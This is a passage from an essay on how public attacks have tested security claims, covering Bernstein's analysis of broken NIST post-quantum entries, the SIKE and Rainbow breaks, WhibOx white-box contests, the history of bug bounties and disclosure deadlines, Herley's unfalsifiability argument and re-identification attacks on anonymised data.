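| AES, 1997–2000 | 15 | 5 | – | 1 |
| SHA-3, 2007–2012 | 51 | 14 | 5 | 1 |
| Post-quantum, 2016–2022 | 69 | 26 | 15 | 4 (and 4 under review) |

Lorenz Panny broke one entry, Guess Again, three weeks after the deadline, with a program so short that Schwabe fits it on one slide. In another early break, Ward Beullens and Simon Blackburn showed how to forge WalnutDSA signatures in under a second.

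NIST has since begun a separate contest for signatures. Its 2022 call attracted 40 entries, which NIST reduced to 14 and then, in May 2026, to nine (The Quantum Insider, *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Signature Algorithms to Third Round*, 2026). The nine include HAWK (NIST, 2026), which AI systems helped to attack in 2026.

### Counting the failures

In his 2023 paper, Bernstein used the post-quantum contest to test the idea that an unbroken scheme deserves trust. He was not neutral, since he had helped design several of the entries and was publishing NIST records released through freedom-of-information litigation. But he published his rules and data, so anyone can check the tally.

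He used all 69 entries, partly so that he could not pick convenient examples. He counted an entry as broken if published work showed that the smallest version its designers had proposed in 2017 was easier to break than AES-128. He ignored later repairs, as well as attacks that worked only on later versions. When the literature left it unclear how much computation an attack would need, he counted the entry as unbroken, so his figures are minimums. This rule kept many lattice-based schemes off the list of broken entries, because estimates of the computation needed to attack them vary enormously.

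The results cover attacks known by 1 November 2023:

| Group | Schemes | Known to be broken | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accepted entries | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Entries still unbroken after round one | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Entries that NIST chose for round two | 28 | 10 | 36% |

(NIST's own list for round two has 26 names. Some of them were mergers of earlier entries, which Bernstein counted separately, and he left out two that he regarded as new schemes.)

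Few of these breaks were borderline. In 20 of the 33 cases, someone had demonstrated the attack or shown that it would take almost no time. Estimates for the other 13 range from 2^35 to 2^121 operations. Only EMBLEM, at the top of that range, might count as unbroken under a different way of estimating the work required.

Bernstein compared the results with the optimistic hypothesis that schemes in each group have at least a 90% chance of being secure. If that were true, ten or more failures among 28 schemes would happen about once in 4,000 tries.

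NIST's selections also failed more often than the pool they came from. NIST chose 28 of the 48 schemes that survived round one, and ten of those have since failed, compared with two of the 20 it passed over. Bernstein calculates that, whatever the underlying failure rate, the probability that a random choice of 28 would contain at least ten failures while the whole pool contained no more than 12 is below 1%. The result is less striking if one takes the 12 failures as given, because the probability of choosing at least ten of them is then about 4%.

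Both calculations assume that schemes fail independently, which Bernstein acknowledges is not true. Four of NIST's ten failed schemes used the same kind of error-correcting code, and a single paper broke them all. Two more were closely related schemes that were also broken together. The ten failures therefore came from about six lines of attack, which is too few to support a firm conclusion about NIST's judgement.

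If the difference is real, it has at least two possible explanations. NIST may have favoured fast schemes, and fast schemes may tend to be weaker. Or cryptanalysts may have concentrated on the schemes that NIST selected, in which case some of the rejected schemes have flaws that nobody has looked for. Six more breaks among the rejected schemes, with none among NIST's selections, would raise the failure rate of the whole pool above that of the selections. Uneven attention probably doesn't explain all of the difference, because NIST rejected some schemes that closely resembled ones it kept, and an attack on one often applied to the other.

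None of the 33 breaks used a quantum algorithm, although the contest was for cryptography meant to resist quantum computers. Bernstein suspects that the rules were partly responsible. They used the difficulty of finding an AES-128 key as a benchmark, which is about 2^128 steps on an ordinary computer and about 2^64 on a quantum one. For almost all entries, the best known attacks were closer to beating the ordinary figure, so cryptanalysts who wanted a break had more reason to improve ordinary attacks. He cites one paper that described a promising quantum attack on lattice schemes but stressed that it did not invalidate any entry's claimed security level. Years passed before anyone worked out in detail what computing resources that attack would need.

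### Rainbow and SIKE

Two of the schemes broken late in the competition had come close to becoming standards. Rainbow was one of three signature finalists in the third round. Its public key is a set of quadratic equations in many unknowns, and a signature is a solution to them. Such equations are hard to solve in general, but the signer builds them with a hidden structure that makes them easy for the signer to solve, much as Merkle disguised an easy knapsack. In 2022 Beullens published an attack that recovers the secret key for Rainbow's smallest version in an average of 53 hours on an ordinary laptop, and NIST did not select Rainbow.

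SIKE came from SIDH, a method published in 2011 for agreeing on a secret key. SIDH uses isogenies, a type of map between elliptic curves. Each user keeps an isogeny secret and publishes the curve it leads to, along with where it sends certain points. SIKE had unusually small keys, and Google and Cloudflare tried it in a large experiment.

Skilled people had tried to break SIKE. In 2019 Chloe Martindale and Lorenz Panny published *How to not break SIDH*. Other research suggested that the known attacks needed more computing resources than people had thought, and SIKE's designers responded by reducing its parameters. In 2021 Craig Costello described its record as "a decade unscathed".

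In July 2022 NIST called SIKE "an attractive candidate for standardization" and moved it to a fourth round. A few weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru released an attack that used the published points to recover the secret. It broke the smallest version then proposed in about ten minutes on a single processor core. Martindale and Luciano Maino found a fast attack independently of them. By 2023 Decru and Sabrina Kunzweiler could break the largest version, which its designers had meant to withstand 2^256 operations, in 11 seconds.

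Cryptographers disagree about whether there were warning signs before SIKE was broken. Schwabe, who helped design three of the four schemes that NIST selected, describes a "full break without any 'warning'". Bernstein cites earlier statements of concern. Still, no partial attack had reduced SIKE's security margin beforehand. Theoretical breaks of AES and SHA-1 left users years to react, but users of SIKE would have had no time, and a larger margin would not have helped them.

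### The odds for a survivor

In *Cryptographic competitions*, Bernstein offers a simple model of the risk. Let p(M) be the probability that someone publishes a break of a new scheme within M months, and p(∞) the probability that someone ever does. Suppose that the organisers of a contest wait 36 months and then choose at random among the schemes still standing. There are three possibilities for each entry:

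- With probability p(36), someone breaks it in time and it drops out.
- With probability p(∞) − p(36), it is breakable but still standing.
- With probability 1 − p(∞), it is secure.

The winner must be an entry that is still standing, which has probability 1 − p(36). The chance that the winner is breakable is therefore

(p(∞) − p(36)) / (1 − p(36))

Bernstein illustrates this with 1,000 imaginary schemes. Attackers break 100 of them in the first 36 months and ten more by month 180. At least ten of the 900 schemes that survived the first 36 months were therefore breakable, so a winner chosen from those 900 is breakable with probability at least 10/900, or about 1.1%. He asks why cryptographers who worry that a user might pick a weak key with probability 2^−64 do not worry more about this.

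The post-quantum contest gives a much higher figure. Suppose NIST had chosen at random at the end of round one, about 14 months after the deadline. Attackers had broken 21 of the 69 entries by then, and 33 by November 2023. The formula gives

(33/69 − 21/69) / (1 − 21/69) = 12/48 = 25%

Waiting longer would have helped. Judging by the dates of the papers Bernstein cites, attackers had broken about 30 entries within 36 months. Of the remaining 39, only NTS-KEM, Rainbow and SIKE (about 8%) appear on his list of later failures. That share could still rise, since attackers had had only three more years when he made the list.

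The model optimistically assumes that the public eventually finds every attack a secret attacker could find. It also assumes that schemes fail independently and that organisers choose among them at random, though in practice they often prefer faster ones.

To account for that preference, Bernstein divides the schemes into fast and slow ones and assumes that the fastest survivor wins. If p1(M) is the probability of a public break for a fast scheme, and there are F fast entries, the probability that all of them are eliminated is p1(36)^F. With ten fast entries that each have a one in two chance of being broken, this happens about once in 1,000 contests. A fast scheme therefore almost always wins, and the earlier formula, with p1 in place of p, gives roughly the risk that it is breakable. If fast schemes are more likely to have flaws that take a long time to find, choosing the fastest survivor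 is riskier than choosing one at random. Nobody seems to have collected the data needed to tell whether they are.

### What contests encourage

Fast schemes warrant some suspicion, since designers can usually gain speed by giving up security margin. In the AES contest, NIST wrote that Serpent appeared to offer a high security margin and Rijndael an adequate one. Serpent had 32 rounds, and Biham estimated that it needed at least 17. Rijndael had ten, and he estimated that it needed at least eight. But Serpent was slower, taking 1,800 processor cycles to encrypt a block in Biham's measurements, compared with 1,276 for Rijndael. NIST's only complaints about Serpent concerned performance, and it chose Rijndael.

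Bernstein writes that he gave his own cipher, Salsa20, no more than 20 rounds because of what had happened to Serpent. The committee of eSTREAM, a European contest for stream ciphers, then selected a 12-round version, although he recommended 20. Pressure to use fewer rounds does not always decide the outcome, as NIST's choice of Keccak shows.

Few people have the skill to do cryptanalysis in public, and each contest also gives them dozens of schemes to examine that would not otherwise exist. An entry may therefore get no more scrutiny per year than it would have got without a contest. NESSIE, a European research project, complained that the effort spent on the five AES finalists was very limited compared with the 17 person-years that IBM had put into DES. The eSTREAM committee narrowed 34 ciphers to eight over three years. One of the eight, F-FCSR, was then broken by an attack that needed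 only 13 megabytes of its output, and the organisers removed it five months after announcing their selection.

Bernstein's last objection is that his own profession benefits when schemes fail. Academics are paid mainly to publish, and each failure gives them a reason to write about new attacks and new designs. He imagines a contest in which every cipher must have twice as many rounds as it seems to need. This would protect users from most later attacks but make papers harder to publish, so cryptographers have a motive to call such a rule wasteful. They also lose little when their schemes fail, because by custom they blame the scheme and not its designers.

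Bernstein offers no data for this argument, and the custom has advantages too. Merkle kept his standing after losing his wagers, and designers who expected disgrace would be less willing to let others attack their work. But Bernstein does identify a gap in the field's rewards, because a cryptographer can build a reputation on a clever design or attack but has much less to gain from persuading people to use a dull scheme with a wide security margin.

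### The case for contests

Bernstein does not want to abolish contests. He writes that he can think of many more failures among algorithms chosen without a contest. On his website, he says the AES contest is generally viewed as having produced "a tremendous increase in confidence" in some block ciphers.

The record of AES supports that view. NIST chose it in 2000, and the 2011 break took only about two bits off the strength of AES-128. Its more serious problem is that many programs run it by looking up values in tables, and an attacker who times the lookups can sometimes work out the key. NIST and Rijndael's designers had said that such lookups were not vulnerable to timing attacks. In 2019, Bernstein's own contest, CAESAR, selected six ciphers for encrypting and authenticating messages, and five years later he knew of no public failure in any of them.

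The timing of the post-quantum failures also counts in the contest's favour. Researchers broke Rainbow before NIST made its selection and SIKE while NIST was still considering it, so neither became a standard. None of the four schemes that NIST selected in 2022 is among Bernstein's 33.

Outsiders also found faults in the eventual winners while there was time to fix them. Schwabe lists several from his own teams' entries. Within a month of the deadline, Peter Pessl reported a bug in the software for Dilithium, a signature scheme, that let attackers recover keys. The first security proof for Kyber, an encryption scheme, turned out not to apply to the version the team had submitted. In April 2022, Sydney Antonov found an attack on some versions of SPHINCS+, another signature scheme, that needed less computation than their claimed security levels allowed.

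Castryck and Decru published their attack on SIKE in 2022, before NIST had made a final decision on it. That timing was partly luck, because nothing guaranteed that anyone would find the attack by then. Bernstein points out that organisers who reject every scheme with a known break will always seem to have a perfect record on the day they choose. Mistakes show up only later, when more people depend on the result. By April 2025, according to Schwabe, Kyber (now called ML-KEM) was used for more than 100 billion connections a day at Cloudflare alone.

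Bernstein's figures show that surviving a year or so of public attack is weak evidence of security, even when the attackers are experts with good reasons to succeed. They cannot show that contests are worse than other ways of choosing schemes, because he did not compare them. The experts' opinions may add information. Some warned about MD5, and others about knapsack schemes, before anyone could break them. For CAESAR, Bernstein recruited leading cryptographers to the selection committee so that they could act on suspicions they could not yet turn into attacks. He also required every designer to explain how someone might have hidden a weakness in the cipher. He admits he cannot prove that expert judgement works better than choosing the fastest unbroken scheme.

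### Paying breakers by how long the target lasted

In NIST's contests, breakers get their reward indirectly, through publications and the elimination of rivals. The organisers of the WhibOx contests wrote a reward for breakers into the rules. These contests concern white-box cryptography, which tries to hide a key inside software, such as a payment app, that runs on the attacker's own machine. The attacker can read, pause and alter the program. Researchers had found it very hard to hide keys securely this way, and some companies were relying on secret designs of their own.

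WhibOx's *CHES 2017 Capture the Flag Challenge* describes the first contest, which ran from May to September 2017. Designers posted programs that encrypted with AES-128 under a hidden key, and breakers tried to extract the key. Participants could stay anonymous and did not have to explain their designs or attacks.

A breaker's score did grow with the target's survival time, though only the breaker's best result counted. Under WhibOx's *Competition Rules*, a program that was still unbroken after n days received n more points, for a total of n(n+1)/2. A breaker who submitted the correct key got a score equal to the program's current total, unless he or she already had a higher one:

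new score = max(old score, program's current points)

Someone who broke 50 programs, each on its first day, would have no more points than someone who broke one. A program's points fell towards zero in the days after its first break, so later breakers earned less. A server tested each submitted key on stored examples of plaintext and ciphertext, so no judge had to decide whether a break was real.

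Designers posted 94 programs, and breakers extracted the key from every one, usually within a day. The longest-lasting program, by Alex Biryukov and Aleksei Udovenko of the University of Luxembourg, survived for 28 days and earned 406 points (28 × 29 / 2). A team from the company CryptoExperts broke it and came first among the breakers, also with 406 points. Biryukov and Udovenko came second among the breakers with 78 points, the total for a program that had lasted 12 days. Two members of the CryptoExperts team also sat on the organising committee, although a university ran the server.

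With this rule, organisers do not have to guess which targets will be hard, because a target becomes more valuable as other people fail to break it. But it also gives breakers a reason to wait. Someone who extracts a key on day five can claim 15 points immediately or wait until day ten and claim 55. Waiting carries little risk, because if another breaker submits first, the program loses one point at once and no more for 24 hours, so a breaker with a key in reserve could still submit it that day. This does no harm in a game, but a similar rule for software in real use would reward people for keeping flaws secret.

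The organisers adjusted the rewards in later contests. In 2019, according to WhibOx, efficient programs earned points faster. Biryukov and Udovenko's best program scored 3,308 while no breaker scored more than 728, so it was evidently still unbroken when the contest ended. Researchers later broke all three winning programs. In 2021 designers had to hide a signing key instead, and first prize was $750 for breakers and $500 for designers. The top breaking team had fewer breaks than the third-placed team, 85 against 92, but it had broken the highest-scoring program, according to the results on the WhibOx site.

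In 2024 designers and breakers received equal prizes. The security company IDEMIA wrote the best program, and a team mostly from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security wrote the second best. Both teams also placed among the breakers, with equal scores. After entrants asked about using several accounts, the organisers clarified on the WhibOx site that nobody may break a program they helped to write. Without that rule, a designer could post a program with a secret weakness, wait for its points to build up, and collect them by breaking it.

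## Bug bounties and disclosure deadlines, 1995 to 2024

Breakers in the WhibOx contests were all looking for a hidden key, but ordinary software has no single target like that. A web browser has millions of lines of code and hundreds of features, and nobody has written a full security definition for one. Software companies still pay strangers to break their products. Hiring people to break into computers is an older practice, and some of the first people hired thought it was a poor way to make computers secure.

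### Penetrate and patch

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share computers. To test whether this was safe, "tiger teams" logged in as ordinary users and tried to reach files they had no right to see. James Anderson, a consultant, wrote up the work of an Air Force panel in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972). He reported that no known tiger team had ever failed, but he doubted the value of the exercise because the result depended on who was on the team, and fixing the flaws they found gave no assurance that they had found them all. He wrote that if a team ever did fail, one could conclude only that "the security state of the system is unknown".

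Two Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, then attacked Multics, which they considered the most secure operating system on the market. Its manufacturer, Honeywell, had turned down a proposal to improve it, saying it was already secure enough, and the Air Force wanted evidence to the contrary. The attacks took 257 hours of work and $1,560 of computer time, according to their 1974 report, reprinted in *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002). Karger and Schell thought a recent computer science graduate with nine months' experience of Multics could have done the same.

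They also planted a trap door to see whether Honeywell's quality checks would catch it. It was a few hidden instructions that could have let in anyone who knew a password, but they left it one instruction short of working. Honeywell unknowingly shipped it to customers, including the Pentagon. The report hinted that the trap door existed, but auditors at General Motors didn't come across it until about a year later.

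Honeywell corrected all the software errors the team had reported, but the corrections created a new hole, and the team used it to break in again. Schell (1979), in *Computer Security*, described a "penetrate and patch treadmill". In his experience, new attackers found new holes even after earlier teams had found all they could. The designer had to close every hole, while the enemy needed only one. He thought the greater danger would come when tiger teams began to fail, because people would then believe the computers were safe.

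Schell's alternative was the security kernel, a small piece of software and hardware that checks every attempt to read or change data. Its designers write down the access rules as a mathematical model, prove that the rules prevent leaks, and then verify that the kernel follows the model. This amounts to a security definition for one part of the computer. The Air Force cancelled its kernel work in 1976. In *A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System*, Hebbard, Fishman and colleagues defended penetration testing as a cost-effective tool to use until designs like the kernel arrived. In 2002 Karger and Schell still complained that the main vendors ignored kernels, so penetration testing had been a stopgap for about 30 years.

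When someone found a security flaw in the 1970s, few people heard about it. *Revision 6 of the list of Multics security holes* (Saltzer, 1974) went to about 20 named colleagues and listed the known holes that nobody had yet fixed. Someone who found a flaw could earn the respect of the people who received such a list, but an outsider had little to gain by looking for one.

### Bounties, contests and deadlines

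In September 1995 Ian Goldberg and David Wagner, two students at Berkeley, revealed a way to break the encryption in the Netscape Navigator web browser in 25 seconds. Community ConneXion (1995), a small internet provider in Berkeley, responded by offering a reward to anyone who exposed flaws in software advertised as secure. Three weeks later Netscape announced a "Bugs Bounty".

A pseudonymous critic quoted the rules of Netscape's bug bounty at length in *Bugs Bounty??* (1995), a mocking post to a mailing list for cryptography enthusiasts. Netscape would pay $1,000 to the first person to report a security bug that the company could reproduce and that was "severe as defined by Netscape". Finders of lesser security bugs could choose an item from the company's shop, and finders of other serious bugs entered a draw for mugs and polo shirts. Netscape would own every entry, and the quoted rules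 set no deadline for fixing the bugs.

The critic then tried to claim the bounty for a feature that Netscape had advertised. "Server push" let a website keep a connection open and send new data to the browser at any time. The critic argued that this gave strangers control over the user's machine, and so counted as a security flaw under a US Defense Department standard. Because there was no agreed definition of a security flaw, only Netscape could decide whether the feature qualified. Nine years later, Mozilla (2004) likewise offered $500 for critical bugs in its software "as judged by" its staff.

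Finders who disliked a vendor's judgement could publish the flaw, a practice called full disclosure. They gained a reputation, and the vendor had to rush out a fix while its customers were exposed. In 2007 Bruce Schneier called full disclosure a "damned good idea", arguing that companies had ignored private reports until finders began to publish. Marcus Ranum, another security expert, doubted it had made anyone safer. An engineer writing on a Microsoft (2007) blog thought both were at least partly wrong, and called the economics highly asymmetrical because a finder spends at most a few thousand dollars on a flaw.

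The Pwn2Own contest, which began in April 2007 at a security conference in Vancouver, let finders demonstrate flaws in public without publishing the details. The organisers set out Apple laptops, and anyone who broke into one could keep it. Dino Dai Zovi found a flaw in Apple's QuickTime software overnight, and his friend Shane Macaulay used it at the conference to take over a laptop, which Macaulay kept. The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), a business that buys flaws and reports them to vendors, paid $10,000 for the details and passed them to Apple, which released a fix within two weeks.

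In 2009 Charlie Miller won at the Pwn2Own hacking contest with a flaw in Apple's Safari browser that he had known about for a year. He had brought two flaws to the previous contest, but each person could win only once, so he saved the second. The WhibOx contest rules gave breakers a similar reason to wait, but Miller's wait left a flaw unfixed in a browser that millions of people were using.

At the same conference Miller, Dai Zovi and Alexander Sotirov announced "No More Free Bugs", a pledge to stop giving vendors valuable work for nothing. Other buyers did pay. According to *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019), published by Trail of Bits, a consultancy that Dai Zovi and Sotirov helped to found after the protest, a usable flaw unknown to the vendor can fetch up to millions of dollars. The protest did not oblige vendors to do anything. Google started paying for flaws in its Chrome browser in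 January 2010, and Mozilla raised its top reward to $3,000 that July, but it is hard to tell how much the protest influenced either decision.

Google's Project Zero, founded in 2014, put pressure on vendors through publication deadlines. Its researchers earn salaries for finding flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. They report each flaw privately and publish the details after 90 days, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. A vendor whose fix is nearly ready can get 14 more days. Google added this rule after one company's monthly update fell two days past the deadline. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets seven days.

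Project Zero (2019, since updated) explains that its researchers had let vendors set the timetable for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. By July 2025 the team had reported 2,131 flaws under its disclosure deadline and had published only 95 of them before users could get a fix. One vendor responded 40% faster than before. If a vendor refuses to fix a flaw, the team publishes the report with its assessment of the vendor's reply, which gives the vendor a reason to read reports carefully.

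One objection to disclosure deadlines is that publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. Project Zero replies that a working attack needs several flaws, of which it usually publishes only one, and that anyone able to supply the rest could probably have managed without its help. Project Zero is judging its own policy, and it admits that some vendors may be fixing the flaws it reports first, at the expense of those reported by others. Google (2015) defended deadlines by citing Yahoo's, which was 90 days, and ZDI's, which was 120.

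### What counts as a flaw

None of these schemes needed a full definition of security, because the people running them found substitutes. The most important is a concrete effect that nobody would defend as intended behaviour. If a stranger can run any code they choose on someone's laptop, the owner does not need a theory to see that something is wrong. Google bases its bounty tables on such effects. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) explains that the tables list a maximum reward for each type of flaw, such as remote code execution or unrestricted access to a database. Reviewers then adjust the sum for the quality of the report and for anything that limits the attack.

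Finders also need a way to show which flaws they found. Since 1999 the CVE list, run by the US non-profit MITRE, has given publicly known flaws numbers such as CVE-2016-7613. Vendors, customers and researchers can use the number to make sure they are discussing the same flaw, and finders can list it on a CV much as academics list papers.

The third substitute is a severity score from 0 to 10, known as CVSS. Version 3.1, from 2019, works as follows for a flaw that affects only the component containing it:

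1. The scorer rates the damage to confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) as 0, 0.22 or 0.56 each. The impact is 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)].
2. The scorer picks four more numbers for where the attacker must be, how difficult the attack is, what access it requires, and whether a user has to do something. Exploitability is 8.22 times their product.
3. The score is the sum of the two, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. (If there is no damage, it is 0.)

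Suppose anyone on the internet can easily take over a machine without an account or any help from its user. The impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.87, and the exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. The sum is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8. If the user has to click a link first, the last 0.85 becomes 0.62 and the score falls to 8.8.

The decimal places suggest more precision than the score has, since the weights reflect expert judgement rather than measured harm. The score also describes one flaw at a time, although attackers often chain several that look minor separately. It does not estimate how likely anyone is to use the flaw. All three substitutes apply only to flaws someone has found, so none shows how many remain. A product may have few CVE numbers because it is well built or because nobody has tried to attack it.

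Bounties are also poorly suited to criticism of design decisions. The critic of server push argued that browsers should not trust websites so much, but had no stolen file or hijacked machine to show. A bounty programme has no obvious way to pay for that argument, whatever its merits.

### What the bounties bought

Wagner, who had helped to break Netscape's encryption, later studied whether bounties were good value. Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, examined three years of payments for Chrome and Firefox:

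| | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | about $580,000 | about $570,000 |
| Bounties paid | 501 | 190 |
| Average bounty | about $1,160 | $3,000 |
| Share of patched flaws in security advisories | 28% | 24% |

The Chrome and Firefox programmes each cost about $190,000 a year, which the researchers judged to compare well with hiring full-time staff. Chrome's rewards were usually small, with a chance of a large one, while Firefox paid a fixed amount. Chrome's programme found more than twice as many flaws for about the same money, but the browsers differed in many other ways, so the payment scheme may not be the reason.

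Bounties look cheap partly because the company pays outside researchers only when they find a bug, whereas it pays employees a salary even in months when they find nothing. In both programmes, the typical recipient had earned a single reward.

Trail of Bits reports figures from "Fixing a Hole", a Facebook-funded study of 61 programmes on the HackerOne platform over 23 months and Facebook's own programme over 45 months. The 7% of participants who had sold ten or more bugs collected 1,622 of the 4,145 bounties, or 39%. The top seven participants in Facebook's programme averaged $34,255 a year, slightly less than a pest control worker in Mississippi, and the top six on HackerOne averaged $16,544. Trail of Bits, which sells consulting services, concludes that companies would do better to hire consultants. Some participants did earn much more than these averages, including one who made $183,000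 from Facebook in 21 months.

Companies also have to sort through many worthless submissions. Only 4–5% of submissions to the public programmes of Google, Facebook and GitHub qualified for payment, according to Trail of Bits. Cryptographers had the same problem with amateur cipher designs and solved it by ignoring unknown designers, but a bounty programme that did this would lose the outsiders it is meant to attract.

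Higher rewards seem to lead to better work. In July 2024 Google raised the rewards in its main programme by up to 200%. Wang and colleagues, most of them at Google, compared the months before and after, using 957 flaws that 487 people had reported in 2023 and 2024. They also looked at two Google programmes whose rewards had not changed. The number of high-value flaws rose after the increase, partly because experienced researchers turned to more serious targets and skilled newcomers joined.

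The study covers only six months of higher rewards, and in October Google launched a separate programme for its cloud products, which may have attracted attention by itself. No other large company raised its rewards in the same period, so some of Google's gain may have come from researchers spending less time on its competitors' products.

Sridhar and Ng (2021) also concluded from a large set of HackerOne's private data that bounties are cost-effective for companies of all types. Ng worked at HackerOne, and much of the best evidence in this field comes from companies that run bounty programmes, because they hold the records.

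### Whether the flaws run out

Paying for a flaw, even at a low price, is worthwhile only if fixing it makes the software safer. Fixing 50 serious flaws makes an attacker's job much harder if the program contains 60, but makes almost no difference if it contains 10,000. With that many flaws, the cycle of finding and patching that Schell described never ends.

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), the security consultant Eric Rescorla examined records of reported software flaws for signs that there were fewer left to find. Rescorla could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a given piece of software at a constant rate for years. That would make the benefit of finding them doubtful, because publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can study it to learn what was wrong and then attack anyone who has not installed it.

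In a mailing-list discussion of the paper, Rescorla pointed out that a flaw does no harm if its finder keeps quiet and no attacker ever discovers it. Thor Lancelot Simon objected that, in his experience, different people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla agreed that the question was open and needed more study. Ariel Waissbein, of the company Core Security, also objected, arguing that the real gain comes when the field learns from its mistakes and finds ways to prevent whole classes of flaw. Counting flaws in existing programs would not measure that benefit.

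OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first, provided better data. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) found signs that its flaws were running out. Ozment corrected this result when a larger data set, covering 15 versions over seven and a half years, showed that the decline started later and was slower. Using that data set, *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter) found that 62% of the flaws reported during the period had been there at the start. It took more than two and a half years for people to report the first half of these old flaws, but the rate of reporting eventually fell. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years, added nine years of Firefox, and found that both became less vulnerable with age, though not necessarily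 because developers had learned to write safer code.

*Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) reached a different conclusion about other software. It examined 292 reports for Mozilla's software, 66 for the Apache web server and 21 for the related product Tomcat, and found no sign that fixes were becoming rarer. For Mozilla, the number of fixes rose and fell with the number of people making them. This is a problem for all such studies, since a fall in reports may mean that fewer flaws remain or that fewer people are looking.

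*Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) describes a "honeymoon" between a program's release and the discovery of its first flaw, and attributes it mainly to attackers' unfamiliarity with the program. A lack of known flaws in the first few months is therefore weak evidence of quality, as it was for the ciphers in NIST's contests.

From these numbers I conclude only that old code that changes slowly seems to get safer as people fix it, at least in a project as careful as OpenBSD. Most commercial software keeps changing, and new code brings new flaws. All these studies also predate AI systems finding flaws in large numbers.

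### Rules that nobody can refute

Breaking a system can show that its protections are too weak, but it cannot show that any of them is unnecessary. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that this leaves the field unable to correct half of its mistakes. His reasoning goes like this:

1. Anyone who sees a system fail knows that it was insecure.
2. No observation can establish that a system is secure, because the next attack might succeed.
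3. Suppose an expert claims that no system is secure without some measure X. To refute the claim, a critic needs a system that lacks X and is secure.
4. By step 2, the critic can never show that a system is secure, so nobody can refute the claim.

Breaking a system that has a security measure can show that the measure is not enough, but there is no comparable way to show that a measure is unnecessary, so experts keep adding rules without a way to rule any out. In slides for a talk, Herley calculates how much a user must remember to follow two standard password rules together. A user who gives each of 100 accounts a random 40-bit password and never reuses one must remember 100 × 40 = 4,000 bits, plus another 524 to recall which password goes with which account. The total is equivalent to memorising 1,361 digits of pi.

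A commenter on the Schneier on Security post *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016) replied that security is a matter of degree. We may not be able to call a system secure, but we can sometimes call it more secure than another against a particular opponent. This is a good answer to some of Herley's examples. A company could apply a password rule to half of its accounts and count the thefts in each half. But this would only test whether the rule reduces theft. An expert who insists the rule is necessary could still say that the accounts without it had been lucky.

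Another response is to accept that security claims are never final. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that they should evolve through counterexamples, as scientific theories do in Karl Popper's philosophy, with one person refuting a claim and whoever made it revising it. Bounty programmes already work roughly like this, but they pay for successful attacks, which refute only claims that a protection is sufficient. Herley agrees that those claims get corrected. The programmes don't pay people for showing that a vendor could safely drop a precaution.

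Cryptographers can sometimes prove that a measure is necessary because they have defined failure exactly. For example, they have proved that no deterministic cipher is secure under the IND-CPA definition. Nobody can prove that a password rule is necessary until its supporters say which attacks it should stop, and how often.

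## How broken privacy methods led to a definition of privacy, 1997 to 2020

Hospitals, governments and companies used to delete the names from their records, publish the data as "anonymous", and promise that nobody could identify the people in it. This promise was as vague as those behind password rules, because it did not specify who might try to identify people or what else that person might know. Researchers broke one such scheme after another, and their attacks helped produce a definition of privacy that also covers attacks nobody has thought of yet.

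### The governor's medical record

In the mid-1990s the Massachusetts Group Insurance Commission, which insured state employees, released records of their hospital visits without names or addresses. Governor William Weld assured the public that removing these details protected patients. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, knew that Weld lived in Cambridge, and she bought the city's voter list for $20. It gave each voter's name and address, along with their ZIP code, birth date and sex, which also appeared in the hospital records. Six people on the list shared Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his ZIP code, so she could pick out Weld's medical record.

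Sweeney warned in *Weaving Technology and Policy Together to Maintain Confidentiality* that organisations were releasing data that merely "look anonymous". She wrote elsewhere that anonymity is "in the eye of the beholder", because whether a record identifies someone depends on what other lists the reader has.

The case had a large influence on US health privacy rules, but Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, questioned how much it proved. Voter rolls usually miss about 30% of the people in an area, according to *Assessing the real risks of re-identifying patient data*, so an unregistered man in the same ZIP code could have shared Weld's birth date. Barth-Jones thought the match was convincing mainly because newspapers had covered Weld's hospital stay. His criticism of the voter-list method is fair, but news coverage can identify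 other patients too. Sweeney's *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know* compared newspaper stories about hospital visits with Washington State health records and found the matching record 43% of the time. The state then tightened its rules.

### Hiding each person in a group

Sweeney and Pierangela Samarati proposed a remedy called k-anonymity. The publisher first decides which attributes an outsider might know, such as age and ZIP code. These are the quasi-identifiers. The publisher then blurs them until every record shares its quasi-identifiers with at least k − 1 others. Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, illustrate the result with two imaginary hospitals whose patients all have ZIP codes beginning with 130:

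| Hospital | Age group | Conditions of the patients in the group |
|---|---|---|
| First (k = 4) | under 30 | AIDS, heart disease, viral infection (2) |
| | 30 to 39 | cancer (4) |
| | 40 and over | cancer, heart disease, viral infection (2) |
| Second (k = 6) | under 35 | AIDS, flu, tuberculosis (2), cancer (2) |
| | 35 and over | tuberculosis, viral infection (2), cancer (3) |

Someone who knows that a 36-year-old neighbour went to the first hospital can narrow his record down to four. All four patients have cancer, so the scheme reveals his diagnosis even though it hides which record is his.

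Other researchers responded with ℓ-diversity, which requires a mixture of conditions in every group. In one version, if p is the share of a group with each condition, the group must satisfy

−Σ p log p ≥ log ℓ

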